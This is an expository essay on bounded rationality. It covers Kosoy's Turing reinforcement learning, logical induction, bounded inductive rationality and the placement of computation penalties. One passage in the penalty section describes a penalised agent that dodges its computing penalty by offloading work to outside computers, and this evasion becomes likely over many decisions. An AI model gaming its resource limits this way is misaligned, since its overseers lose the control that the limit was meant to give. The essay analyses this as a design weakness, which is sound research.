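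Kosoy replied that Demski was asking what happens inside an algorithm, whereas she prefers to state what the algorithm should achieve, usually a bound on regret, and then look for one that achieves it. These bounds depend only on reward, but the algorithms she uses to prove them do make predictions. They pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and act for a while as if it were true. Prediction is therefore justified by its effect on reward, and she wanted to know exactly what mathematical puzzles would contribute.

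### The core and the envelope

Her own suggestion, which she described as half-baked, was to connect a reinforcement learner to a computer and let the learner run any program on it for some finite time. She called this *Turing reinforcement learning* because the computer is a universal Turing machine.

The agent now has two parts. The *core* is the learning program, which decides what to do and what to compute. The *envelope* is the attached computer, which runs the programs that the core requests and returns their outputs. Requests and outputs pass through an *internal interface*, while actions and percepts pass through the usual external one. In the notation of the standard model, the core sends an action $a_t$ and a request $q_t$ at each step, where the request names a program and a time limit. It receives a percept $e_t$ and an output $y_t$, which is blank if the program has not finished.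 A policy then has the form

$$\pi(a_t, q_t \mid a_1 q_1 e_1 y_1 \cdots a_{t-1} q_{t-1} e_{t-1} y_{t-1}).$$

The policy therefore covers both the agent's queries to the computer and its actions in the world. The two chess programs that find the same moves, one by looking them up in a table and the other by searching, now have different policies if the search runs on an envelope.

However, the model still does not represent or penalise the core's own computation. If the core worked out what a program prints before deciding whether to request it, the model would not record that work. The model is informative only if the core is fairly simple and leaves the heavy computation to the envelope.

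Russell and Wefald's agents also chose their computations, but the later theory of Hay and colleagues took the probabilities of the results as given. Kosoy's core has to learn about the results of programs as it learns about the world. Its prior includes the fact that the same program always gives the same answer. It might include a little more about how programs work, but Kosoy doubts that the algorithm could be even weakly feasible if the prior included anything as strong as proving theorems from the axioms of arithmetic.

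*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that the full truth about computations is uncomputable, so the core cannot hold a complete and correct theory of what programs do. Kosoy therefore uses *incomplete hypotheses*, each of which describes some regularity and leaves everything else open. One such hypothesis might be that a certain display always shows whatever program $P$ prints. This leaves open both the weather and what $P$ prints.

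An incomplete hypothesis does not assign a probability to every event, so the agent cannot always calculate a policy's expected reward. It can instead choose the policy that guarantees the most reward, however the things the hypothesis leaves open turn out. Kosoy considers this rule, called *maximin*, the natural one for reinforcement learning.

In the program-guessing game, a hypothesis can specify the rules but leave open what each program prints. Under this hypothesis, running a one-step program and repeating its output guarantees 0.9, more than declining or flipping a coin, so the agent should run the program. The ideal policy $\pi^*(p) = \text{out}(p)$ still exists as a function, but the hypothesis gives no reason to prefer it to any other fixed rule for guessing, since any of them might be wrong.

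This also removes the permanent regret that the agent had under the standard theory. An agent that runs every program loses nothing relative to the best that its hypothesis can guarantee, which is 0.9 a round.

Kosoy's main argument for the computer was that it lets the agent use its resources better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a hypothesis is either in the prior or not, so the designer decides in advance what the agent will use its computing power for. With an envelope, a hypothesis can refer to a program that takes a lot of computation without requiring the agent to run it, and the core can decide when running it is worthwhile. She expected such agents to satisfy better guarantees than ordinary learners with the same resources, though she had not yet worked out the details.

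### Reasoning before observing

A few days later Kosoy used the model to make Demski's intuition precise. Her argument is about a short, slow program and a long, fast program that compute the same function.

Imagine a door with a display. In each round the display shows a number $x$, and the agent has a thousand steps in which to answer 0 or 1. The door then reveals the right answer, and a correct reply earns 1. Long quiet intervals separate the rounds. The right answer is always the output of a program $P_1$, which tries out every possibility. Another program, $P_2$, gets the same answers from a long list of shortcuts. The door and all the numbers here are illustrative:

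| | $P_1$ | $P_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 50 bits | 500 bits |
| Running time | 1,000,000 steps | 100 steps |
| Hypothesis about the door | $H_1$: the answer is $P_1(x)$ | $H_2$: the answer is $P_2(x)$ |
| Prior weight | about $2^{-50}$ | about $2^{-500}$ |
| Rounds needed to learn it at the door | about 50 | about 500 |
| Fast enough to answer in time | no | yes |

The number of rounds follows from the prior weights. A random guess has an even chance of being right, so each correct prediction doubles a hypothesis's weight relative to guessing. A hypothesis that starts at $2^{-50}$ needs about 50 correct predictions to catch up, and one that starts at $2^{-500}$ needs about 500.

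The agent can therefore learn $H_1$ quickly by running $P_1$ on old numbers during the quiet intervals and comparing the results with the answers the door revealed. But it can't use $H_1$ to open the door, because $P_1$ takes a million steps and the door allows a thousand. It could answer in time with $H_2$, but learning $H_2$ by observation would take 500 rounds.

The agent can also use the envelope in its free time to run $P_1$ and $P_2$ on inputs it chooses and check whether they agree. Kosoy writes $M$ for the hypothesis "$H_1 = H_2$", which amounts to the claim that the two programs compute the same function. $M$ has to specify $P_2$, so it is about as complex as $H_2$ and takes about 500 comparisons to learn. Each comparison takes just over a million steps, about 500 million in total, but none requires the door. $H_1$ and $M$ together imply $H_2$, so after these comparisons and about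 50 rounds of observation, the agent can answer every number in a hundred steps. This saves about 450 rounds of observation. The agent could also compare the programs before it ever sees the door, which is the kind of preparation Demski had in mind.

Kosoy thought that this story could become a general guarantee. Let $H$ be any hypothesis about the world and $M$ any purely mathematical one. The agent should learn to exploit both together once it has enough *physical samples* for the complexity of $H$ and enough *mathematical samples* for the complexity of $M$. She stated this in words, but one can write it as

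$$n_{\text{phys}} \ge f\big({-\log_2 w(H)}\big), \qquad n_{\text{math}} \ge g\big({-\log_2 w(M)}\big),$$

where $w$ is the prior weight and $f$ and $g$ are functions that a proof would have to supply. In the door example, both simply return the number of bits. An ordinary learner has only physical samples, and needs enough of them to cover the complexity of $H$ and $M$ together.

This regret bound was a result still to be proved, and later work sought such bounds under a new name, metacognitive agents. Kosoy had come to think *reinforcement learning* was the wrong term because it assumes a world without traps.

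The argument also leaves out the computation needed to find $P_2$. It counts the samples needed to confirm that $P_2$ works, but the agent must first find it among $2^{500}$ strings of 500 bits, too many for any computer to try. A practical agent would need a class of programs with enough structure to search efficiently, and the guarantee doesn't provide one. Agreement on 500 inputs also doesn't prove that the programs are equivalent. It is good evidence about further inputs of the same sort, but $M$ may fail if the door displays numbers unlike any that the agent has tried.

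### Programs too long to run

Chess almost fits this pattern. The rules are short, and so is a program that searches every line of play to the end. A skilled player's judgement is more like $P_2$, since it gives quick answers but would take a long program to describe. But nobody can complete the full search, and Kosoy's argument requires $P_1$ to need a lot of computation while still being feasible to run. If the agent can never run $P_1$, it can't compare the two programs directly.

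Demski did not want to restrict an agent's puzzles to programs that are sure to halt, because doing so might exclude something useful. Kosoy replied that an agent can consider any program but will never run one for more than a small finite time. She did not believe that giving the agent logic to prove theorems about the programs it can't run would lead to anything tractable that a simpler approach without logic could not also provide.

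Demski instead had in mind an agent that would try out ways of reasoning on programs it *can* run, and then apply the ones that worked to harder cases. A chess player could test a rule of thumb on endgames with a few pieces, which it can solve completely, and then rely on the rule in positions too complicated to solve. Kosoy agreed that this idea had merit. She thought that Turing reinforcement learning could accommodate it, and that studying it did not require formal logic.

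By this point they agreed on much of what such an agent would do, but they wanted different things from a theory. Demski wanted to understand abilities that people clearly have, such as judging how likely an unproved conjecture is to be true. He conceded that formal models of this ability easily become infeasible, so people must be doing it some other way, but he thought the models at least show what doing it well would mean. Kosoy was not convinced that logic has any meaningful connection to earning reward. She could point to models that connect prediction to reward, and she said she would be very interested to see one that did the same for logic.

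Demski was interested in logic partly because of agents that can read each other's source code. Even if two such agents meet only once, each can work out how the other would respond, so the meeting resembles one round of a longer game. Kosoy thought this too could be modelled without theorem-proving. In a game she proposed, each player submits a program that receives the other's code and must have an answer ready at every moment. The run has some chance of ending at each step, and when it ends, the programs' current answers become the players' moves.

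In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program can begin with "cooperate", simulate its opponent, and copy the opponent's answers as they appear, so steps of computation play the role of rounds in a repeated game. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. Suppose also that each step has a 1% chance of ending the run, and that copying takes ten steps. If a program always defects against a copying program, the run has about a 10% chance of ending before the copying program reacts, so the defector gets about 1.4 points on average, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Kosoy observed that if the chance of ending is low enough, two copying programs are in equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by switching.

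### The comparison with logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), from Demski's institute, presents the best-developed theory of reasoning about unfinished calculations. It addresses the difficulty seen in the program-guessing game, which is that probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the result of a known calculation.

For example, if the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is a 7, then "$1+1=2$" logically implies that it is. The laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as confident in a conclusion as in any statement that implies it. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of that digit as of $1+1=2$, even if it has calculated nothing.

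Garrabrant and colleagues replace this requirement with a test based on a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth \$1 if the statement is true and nothing if false. The reasoner's probabilities are the share prices, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half. The reasoner revises its prices over time, while a slow deductive process proves theorems one after another. Roughly, the reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices while risking only a limited amount.

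Suppose a new program arrives every day, half of them print 1, and no fast strategy can detect a pattern. If the reasoner keeps pricing the statement "today's program prints 1" at 70 cents, a trader can sell a share, wait until the program's output is known, and then sell another. The trader will gain 20 cents per share on average, and the total profit will grow without limit. A logical inductor's prices cannot be exploitable in this way, so they must move towards 50 cents. If a fast strategy can find a pattern, the prices must eventually reflect it, often long before anyone has the resources to run the programs.

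Garrabrant and colleagues give a computable algorithm that passes the test. They prove that its beliefs become logically consistent in the limit and that it learns what its own beliefs are without paradox. The algorithm also assigns probabilities to statements like the twin prime conjecture, which no single run of a program is known to settle. Turing reinforcement learning has no comparable way to handle such statements, because its core learns from the outputs of programs that finish.

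In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy accepts that logical induction might be useful inside her own model, but she makes four complaints about its current form. The main one is that its guarantee concerns beliefs and has no link to utility, so it treats a statement on which all the agent's reward depends the same as one that will never matter to the agent.

She also objects that the guarantees hold only in the limit, with no useful rates of convergence. The inductor learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, which she is certain is astronomically inefficient. In the door example, it would have to wait until the sequence reached $P_1$ and $P_2$, while Kosoy's core can have the envelope run them. Garrabrant and colleagues largely concede both points, describing their convergence bounds as poor and writing that the algorithm does not "think about what to think about".

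Her third complaint, that logical induction takes no account of computational complexity, is a little too strong, because the test considers only traders that run in polynomial time. But the reasoner needs far more computation than any one trader, and according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the theory does not yet provide effective estimates of how much it needs for a given task. Finally, a logical inductor does not use what it has learned to improve how it learns. Kosoy thinks an agent with an envelope arguably could, because its learning algorithm is a program, and it can form beliefs about programs.

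The missing link to utility turned out to be the easiest of these to supply. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, keep the idea of testing a reasoner against many fast rivals but judge the rivals by reward. Their agent faces a sequence of decisions. Each time it chooses an option and states an estimate $\alpha^e_t$ of the reward it will get. Its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards $r_t$ on average in the long run:

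$$\limsup_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\alpha^e_t - r_t) \le 0 .$$

The rivals are hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward $h^e_t$. The agent may ignore a hypothesis that promises more than the agent's own estimate only finitely often. If a hypothesis keeps promising more, the agent has to go on testing it by following its recommendation from time to time. The agent may reject it only if its record over the set $M$ of tests,

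$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T} (r_t - h^e_t),$$

falls without limit. In other words, the agent must take every attractive promise seriously until the evidence shows that the hypothesis does not keep it.

One of their examples is close to the program-guessing game. The agent can take a certain 0.6 or bet on a remote binary digit of $\pi$, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing otherwise. Standard decision theory recommends calculating the digit, which may be infeasible. Suppose that the agent faces this choice repeatedly, with new digits that it cannot predict. The hypothesis "take the 0.6" promises 0.6 and always delivers it, so its record never falls. The agent's estimate must therefore rise to at least 0.6, and since the agent is not allowed to overestimate, it must earn that much on average. Betting earns only 0.5 on average, so the agent has to take the certain payment nearly every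 time. A hypothesis that recommends betting and promises 0.9 falls short by an average of 0.4 per test, and the agent may reject it. If the certain payment were 0.4, a hypothesis that recommended betting and promised just under 0.5 would deliver that much on average, and the agent would have to learn to bet.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that agents with limited computing power can meet this standard. The guarantee applies only in the limit, so the agent may choose badly for a long time first. They also argue that no theory could specify the best way to use, say, ten hours of computer time on an arbitrary problem. By design, their agent learns to maximise the reward of the present decision and ignores any effect on later ones. If running a program counted as a separate decision, such an agent would never learn to run one in the guessing game, because the reward arrives only with the answer.

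## Where to charge for computation: the reward, the prior or the choice of policy

In Kosoy's model, running a program makes the agent wait but carries no further penalty, such as one for electricity or memory. Other theorists have added an explicit computation penalty, a term that lowers some score according to the time or memory used. They have attached it to the agent's reward, to its prior and to the rule for choosing its policy, and the resulting agents behave quite differently.

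### In the reward

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) begins with a game much like the guessing game. A player sees a random odd number with $n$ binary digits and has to say whether it is prime. A right answer pays \$2, a wrong one costs \$1,000, and the player can instead give up and take \$1. Game theory normally puts no penalty on computation, so the best strategy is to work out the answer however long the number is. Most people would take the \$1 once the number got long enough, and that seems reasonable.

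In a *machine game*, each player chooses a Turing machine instead of a strategy. The machine $M$ receives the player's private information $t$ and a string of random bits $r$, and its output $M(t;r)$ is the player's move. A complexity function $\mathscr{C}(M,t;r)$ assigns a number to the run, which may stand for running time, memory, the size of the program or even the trouble of switching from another machine. For a single player, the expected utility of a machine is

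$$U(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t,r}\big[u\big(t,\; M(t;r),\; \mathscr{C}(M,t;r)\big)\big].$$

The function $u$ determines how computation affects utility. If $u$ is the reward minus 0.1 for each step, the guessing game with a fixed penalty becomes a machine game. With several players, each player's utility may depend on everyone's complexity, for example when a player only cares about being faster than a rival.

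Halpern and Pass work through the primality game for numbers of about 100 binary digits. Machines that finish in under two units of time cost nothing, and slower ones cost 2. Printing a fixed answer takes one unit, while testing for primality always takes more than two. A machine that tests the number therefore nets $2 - 2 = 0$. A machine that always prints "composite" is right about 97% of the time, because primes of this size are rare, but it loses 1,000 when it is wrong, so its average is about $-27$. The best machine gives up and receives a payoff of 1.

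For any particular number, some machine prints the right answer without doing any arithmetic and earns the full 2, so the machine that is best on average is not the best for any single number. This cannot happen in ordinary game theory, where a strategy that is best on average is also best for each input that can occur.

A charge for computation can also leave a game without an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Without such a charge, the only equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is for both players to choose each move with equal probability. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss $-1$, and the charge is 1 for a deterministic machine and 2 for a randomising one. Against any opponent, some fixed move does at least as well on average as a random mixture and carries a smaller charge, so neither player will randomise. But if both play fixed moves,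 at least one can do better by switching to the move that beats the other's.

Making the first 10,000 steps free does not restore the equilibrium. A machine that tosses at most $T$ coins gives each move a probability of the form $m/2^T$ for some integer $m$, which never equals one third. This hardly matters in practice, because a player can get very close to one third by tossing two coins, assigning a different move to each of three of the four outcomes, and tossing again on the fourth. After 10,000 tosses, the chance of still having no move is $4^{-5000}$. If both players use this method and play rock in that case, neither can gain more than a tiny amount by changing machines.

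Halpern and Pass prove that an exact equilibrium exists if randomising carries no charge, meaning that a machine that picks another machine at random and runs it incurs only the charge for the one it picks. The theorem also requires finitely many possible inputs, a finite set of deterministic machines to choose from, and computable probabilities and payoffs. The charges for computation then become part of a finite table of payoffs, to which Nash's theorem applies.

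The main weakness of this approach is that the theorist chooses the penalty for computation, and can make any computable strategy the best choice in any game by penalising every alternative heavily enough. Halpern and Pass concede this, but reply that people really do keep strategies they know to be inferior because changing is a nuisance. That is a fair point about people, but a theorist who chooses the penalty to fit the behaviour cannot use it to explain that behaviour.

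Charging for computation makes it possible to define quantities that standard theory cannot. Suppose a safe holds a secret worth \$1,000,000, and its combination has 40 binary digits. The first 20 digits carry no information about the secret, so by the usual definition they are worth nothing. But if each attempt costs a cent, trying all $2^{40}$ combinations would cost about \$11 billion, while trying the remaining $2^{20}$ would cost at most about \$10,500. The 20 digits are therefore worth nearly \$1,000,000 to an agent that has to pay for its search.

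### A cost of thinking as a brake

Some AI safety researchers think such a charge could, besides saving resources, reduce the damage an agent does when its designers have defined its score wrongly. An agent that searches exhaustively for the plan with the highest score is likely to find any mistake in that definition. Charging for computation gives the agent a reason to stop at a plan that is good enough.

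A machine that sells lottery tickets shows how this would work. Each ticket carries a random number between 0 and 1, and the player buys as many as they like and then cashes in the highest. If the best ticket so far is $u$, another ticket improves on it by an average of

$$\int_u^1 (x-u)\,dx = \frac{(1-u)^2}{2}.$$

At a price of $c$ per ticket, the player should therefore stop once $u$ reaches $1-\sqrt{2c}$. This threshold is 0.9 if a ticket costs 0.005 and 0.8 if it costs 0.02. The player should buy no tickets if the price is above 0.5, and should always buy another if they are free. If the tickets stand for plans, an agent that follows this rule still maximises its expected utility, but to an observer it seems to accept any plan above a fixed standard.

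An agent penalised for computation also optimises against the way that computation is measured. If the penalty counts only computation on the agent's own processor, the agent does better by having another computer do the work. A stricter rule would have to count that outside computation without also counting all the thinking that people later do as a result of the agent's actions, and it is hard to see how to write such a rule.

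A penalty may offer some protection against this, because an agent that stops at the first adequate plan may not find the dodge. But this protection weakens as the agent makes more decisions. An agent with a 1% chance of finding the dodge at each decision will have found it with probability 63% after 100 decisions and 95% after 300. Once it finds the dodge, it avoids the penalty for thinking and goes back to searching exhaustively.

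The penalty also affects which plans the agent prefers, because carrying out a plan takes computation too. For familiar cases, a lookup table usually takes the least computation. A general method takes longer but also works in unfamiliar cases, so the penalty may make the agent worse at handling them.

### In the prior

One can also penalise the agent's hypotheses for the computation they require, instead of changing the reward. The Solomonoff prior weights programs only by their length. Schmidhuber (2002) objects in *The Speed Prior* that it therefore gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. His *speed prior* is based on the postulate that the total probability of all data that no method can compute within time $t$ is at most inversely proportional to $t$ (*The New AI*).

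Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, propose a variant with a simpler formula:

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \,\to\, x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)} .$$

The sum runs over the programs $p$ that print $x$, and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps each one takes. Doubling a program's running time lowers its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. The postulate follows because, if every program for $x$ takes more than $t$ steps, each term is smaller than $2^{-|p|}/t$, and the factors $2^{-|p|}$ add up to at most 1.

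Schmidhuber's own version runs all programs in phases. In phase $i$, a program $p$ of length $|p|$ gets $2^{i-|p|}$ steps. Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, this gives the same formula with $2^{-2|p|}$ in the numerator, so each extra bit of length divides the numerator by four instead of two.

The door with the display shows that the penalty can slow learning without saving the agent any computation. The right answers came from $P_1$, a program of 50 bits that needs a million steps. $P_2$ computes the same answers in 100 steps but has 500 bits. When it counts the time for a single answer, the variant prior reduces the weight of $P_1$ from $2^{-50}$ to about $2^{-70}$ and the weight of $P_2$ from $2^{-500}$ to about $2^{-507}$, so $P_1$ still has far more weight. The agent now needs about 20 more rounds to learn that $P_1$ controls the door, and each answer still takes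 a million steps after that.

Speed matters more if the running times grow at different rates. Suppose one program needs $n^2$ steps to print the first $n$ symbols, and another needs only $n$ steps but is 20 bits longer. The faster program matches the slower one's weight in the prior when $n$ reaches $2^{20}$, or about a million symbols, and outweighs it from then on. Filan and colleagues prove in general that only the fastest programs contribute to the prior in the long run.

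They also show that the variant predicts well. If a deterministic process generates the data in polynomial time, the variant's number of errors grows only logarithmically with the length of the sequence. But neither the variant nor Schmidhuber's prior can be computed in polynomial time. The best general upper bounds on computation time are exponential for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential for the variant.

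These results support Kosoy's objection in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that limiting the hypotheses usually makes the agent computable but still intractable. An exception is Schmidhuber's prior, which takes only polynomial time to compute along a polynomial-time computable sequence. Even then, an agent that has learned how the world works has to plan. The rules of chess are short and quick to simulate, so they would have high weight under a speed prior, but finding the best move in most positions remains infeasible.

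*Algorithmic Theories of Everything* argues for this prior by imagining a "Great Programmer" who has enormous but limited computing resources and wants to simulate every universe. Such a programmer would choose the fastest method, so an observer should expect to live in a universe that is quick to compute. This argument is speculative, and even if it is right, it does not depend on the agent's own resources. An agent with little computing power has no more reason to expect such a universe than an agent with a lot.

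### In the choice of policy

The usual reason for preferring simple hypotheses does not apply to policies. The probabilities of hypotheses must sum to 1, so raising one means lowering others, and the agent needs some way to rank infinitely many hypotheses. The values of policies have no fixed total, so finding out that one policy is better than expected does not make any other policy worse. An agent that maximises expected reward has no reason to prefer a simple rule to an enormous table that earns the same reward.

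Simple policies may turn up anyway as a by-product of simple hypotheses. Take a learner of the kind Kosoy uses, which samples a hypothesis $H$ and follows the best policy for it, $\pi^*_H$. One can describe this policy by describing $H$ and adding the instruction "find the best policy", so

$$K(\pi^*_H) \le K(H) + c,$$

where $c$ does not depend on $H$. A prior that favours simple hypotheses therefore also favours policies with short descriptions. But a short description may still take an impossibly long time to carry out.

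Another reason is statistical. If 1,000 policies each have a 50% chance of winning any game, and each is tested on ten games, the chance that at least one wins all ten is about 62%. A learner that picks the policy with the best record will therefore often pick one that was just lucky. Considering only a few simple policies reduces this risk. But simplicity here helps the learner predict how well a policy will do, so this is still the ordinary argument for simple hypotheses.

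Practice in deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by reward, gives little support for a separate preference. Three widely used algorithms, A3C, PPO and SAC, add a bonus for the *entropy* of the policy,

$$-\sum_a \pi(a)\ln \pi(a),$$

which is highest when the policy chooses all actions equally often. This encourages varied behaviour, and a varied policy need not have a simple rule behind it. Engineers do often penalise large weights in a network, which tends to keep it simple, but mainly in networks that predict something, such as the value of a move.

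The entropy bonus is a special case of a more general rule from Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*. Their agent starts with a default policy $p_0$, the probabilities with which it would choose if it did not think at all. It then moves to the policy $p$ that maximises

$$\sum_x p(x)\,U(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} .$$

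The first term is the expected utility. The second sum is the *divergence* of $p$ from $p_0$, which is zero if the two are the same and grows as they move apart. If the default chooses all actions equally often, subtracting the divergence is the same as adding an entropy bonus, apart from a constant. The solution is

$$p(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}}{\sum_{x'} p_0(x')\,e^{\beta U(x')}} .$$

With $\beta = 0$ the agent keeps its default, and as $\beta$ grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action.

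The rule came out of work on AIXI. In the preface to his thesis, *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, Ortega (2010) recalls that he first took AIXI for the optimal solution to artificial intelligence, then found it very difficult to scale down. He decided to measure an agent's resources as information. Ortega and Braun assume that the resources needed to narrow down the possibilities depend only on their probability, add up over successive steps, and are greater for less probable results. Only a multiple of $-\log p$ satisfies these assumptions. The same formula gives the work needed to compress a single gas molecule into a fraction $p$ of its box.

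In the guessing game, suppose the default policy gives equal probability to the right answer, the wrong answer and declining, and $\beta = 5$. The agent then answers correctly 88% of the time, declines 12% of the time and is wrong less than 1% of the time. These figures are the same whether the program runs for one step or a million, because the rule penalises information, measured as divergence from the default, and ignores running time. If the default already gives the right answer every time, the agent can follow it without penalty, however long the answer takes to compute.

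$\beta$ roughly measures how many options the agent examines. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) simulate an agent that draws policies at random from a set of a million and accepts or rejects each one by a test that becomes stricter as $\beta$ increases. The number of policies it inspects before accepting one is roughly proportional to $\beta$, and each further inspection adds less utility than the one before. But they assume that every policy takes the same number of steps to evaluate. In the guessing game, evaluating an answer means running the program, so this assumption removes the differences in running time that a charge for computation is meant to capture. Ortega and Braun leave the connection with running time and memory to future work.

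A penalty that depends only on the policy cannot account for running time. A chess program that looks its moves up in a table has the same policy as one that finds the same moves by searching for a week, so both receive the same penalty. Penalising running time requires choosing among programs rather than policies, as bounded optimality does.

Ortega and Braun avoid the regress of metareasoning by not letting the agent reason about its limits. The agent draws options at random until its resources run out, and only an outside observer describes the result as a trade-off. In one of their examples, the agent draws numbers between 1 and 10 and keeps the highest. If each draw costs 0.02, about 35 draws are best, but the agent never calculates this number. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) calls this a fundamental difference from Russell's metareasoning.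 *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) cites applications of the approach to generative neural networks, reinforcement learning and experiments on human behaviour.

### Counting the delay twice

There is a good argument for adding no penalty for computation. If every computation takes time and later rewards count for less, discounting already penalises computation. Let $V(l)$ be the expected discounted reward of an agent program $l$, with all its delays included, and $C(l)$ the amount of computing it does. Maximising $V(l) - \lambda C(l)$ for some positive $\lambda$ can never give a higher $V$ than maximising $V$ directly, and will often give a lower one.

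In the guessing game, running a four-step program earns about 0.66, which is more than the 0.6 for declining. A further penalty of 0.02 per step reduces this to about 0.58, so the agent declines. It gives up 0.06 of discounted reward to avoid a delay that the discount had already taken into account. (The penalty $c$ in the model of Hay and colleagues does not have this problem, because that model has no discounting and $c$ is the only cost of time.)

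The argument works only if delay is the only downside of computation. One of Halpern and Pass's examples has both a discount and a separate computation penalty. Two players play the prisoner's dilemma for $N$ rounds, and both know $N$. In each round they get 3 each if both cooperate and $-3$ each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player $-5$. Under "tit for tat", a player cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which earns 5 instead of 3 in that round. But this requires counting the rounds, which takes memory.

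If memory costs $\alpha$ and the discount factor $\delta$ is between 0.5 and 1, tit for tat on both sides is an equilibrium whenever $N > 2$ and

$$\alpha \ge 2\delta^N .$$

With $\delta = 0.9$ and 50 rounds, a memory charge of about 0.01 is enough to outweigh the gain from betraying in the final round. Discounting makes that gain very small, but it cannot replace the charge, because counting the rounds does not delay any reward.

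Discounting can also misstate the cost of resources other than time, such as electricity. With a discount factor of 0.999999, an agent in the guessing game would run a program for up to about half a million steps to raise its reward from 0.6 to 1, whatever the electricity cost. At the door, the agent could compare programs for 500 million steps during the quiet intervals without losing any reward. This is sensible if the computer would otherwise stand idle, but it wastes money if somebody pays for the power.

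In all these cases, the designers care about the missing cost separately from the agent's speed. They can subtract its actual amount from the reward. The double-counting argument rules out only a further penalty for time.

### The core computes for free

Discounting also doesn't account for the core's own computation, which takes no time in Kosoy's model, and neither would a penalty on requests. In the guessing game, an agent that spends four steps deciding on a one-step run earns only about 0.59, but if a core does the same deliberating, the agent earns 0.9 under the model.

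A penalty on requests would make this worse by giving the agent more reason to move its computing into the core. If the core could work out a program's output itself, the agent would answer at once and receive a reward of 1, compared with 0.9 for using the envelope. A penalty of 0.1 per request would reduce the reward for using the envelope to 0.8, doubling the advantage of the unrecorded computation. Kosoy's incomplete hypotheses keep the agent from favouring a policy that merely happens to guess right, but the core still computes without limit or penalty when it updates its beliefs and decides what to request.

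Machine games have a similar gap. Halpern and Pass charge players for running a machine but not for working out which machine is best. They defend this for players with enough experience to know how the machines behave. For other players, they suggest starting with a small set of machines the player understands, including an option to "think". Thinking may produce new machines or better estimates for the old ones, and the player can stop at any time and act. They also see a difficulty with charging for thinking: if a player has to compute its probabilities and utilities, it is unclear what counts as the best decision before it has computed them.

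Another solution is to give the core a fixed amount of computing per step, as Russell and Subramanian do with their machine $M$. The core then does the same amount of computing at every step under every policy, so penalising it would not change how policies compare. Longer deliberation takes more steps, and discounting lowers the value of the rewards it delays. The core therefore needs no separate penalty, but the theory must define which policies a core of that size can carry out, since the agent is limited to those.

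## Measuring agency by the complexity a policy needs

The penalties described so far change what an agent does, or which agent a designer picks. Kosoy has also used a complexity penalty to work out whether an existing system is pursuing a goal. She asks whether an observer who knows only the system's policy, meaning what it would do after every possible history, can tell if it has a goal and what that goal is.

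*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the reasons for wanting such a test. AIXI is an ideal agent for a utility function and a universal machine chosen in advance, but real agents are not ideal and their utility functions are not given. A theory for recognising agents would help researchers learn what people value, by treating people as agents, and study agents that nobody designed, such as those that evolution produces or that might form inside a trained system.

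An older measure, from Legg and Hutter, defines the intelligence of a policy as roughly its expected utility under the Solomonoff prior. AIXI then has the highest possible intelligence. Kosoy has two objections. First, the measure fixes the utility function by treating reward as part of what the agent observes, so a program that plays chess skilfully in order to lose would score low if the reward were for winning. Second, the measure depends heavily on the choice of universal machine. Changing the machine changes description complexity by at most a constant, but the Legg-Hutter measure has no comparable guarantee. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI may repeat one action forever, and that behaviour would then get the highest score.

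### Every policy is optimal for something

Every policy is optimal for some utility function and some prior, so this property can't distinguish goal-directed policies from others. For any deterministic policy $\pi$, we can define a reward that is 1 as long as every action so far is the one $\pi$ would have chosen, and 0 from the first departure onwards. Following $\pi$ is optimal for this reward under any prior. Similarly, under a prior where the first departure from $\pi$ leads to the lowest possible reward forever, $\pi$ is optimal for almost any reward function. If optimality for some utility function and prior were enough for agency, a system that reads its actions off a list of old coin flips would count as an agent as much as a chess champion does.

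According to Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Armstrong and Mindermann used this kind of reasoning to argue that nobody can ascribe a utility function to a system from its behaviour alone. Kosoy argues that behaviour alone can be enough. A critic of hers remarked that the point underlying Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is much older, and well known in economics and decision theory.

Her argument starts from the problem that the contrived reward contains the whole policy. Describing the goal requires describing all of the behaviour, so the goal explains nothing. "It is trying to win at chess", on the other hand, is a short statement that explains a huge number of moves. This suggests counting a policy as goal-directed if it is much more complex than the goal and beliefs that explain it.

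With description complexity, the test seems impossible to pass. As before, one can describe the optimal policy $\pi$ for a utility function $U$ and a prior $\zeta$ by describing $U$ and $\zeta$ and adding the instruction "find the best policy", so

$$K(\pi) \le K(U) + K(\zeta) + c .$$

An optimal policy is therefore never much more complex than its explanation. But carrying out the instruction may take an enormous amount of computation, and Kosoy's first solution was to include that computation in the measure.

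### The complexity measure C

Her measure applies to any function, such as a policy, that reads symbols one at a time and, after each one, gives a probability for every possible output.

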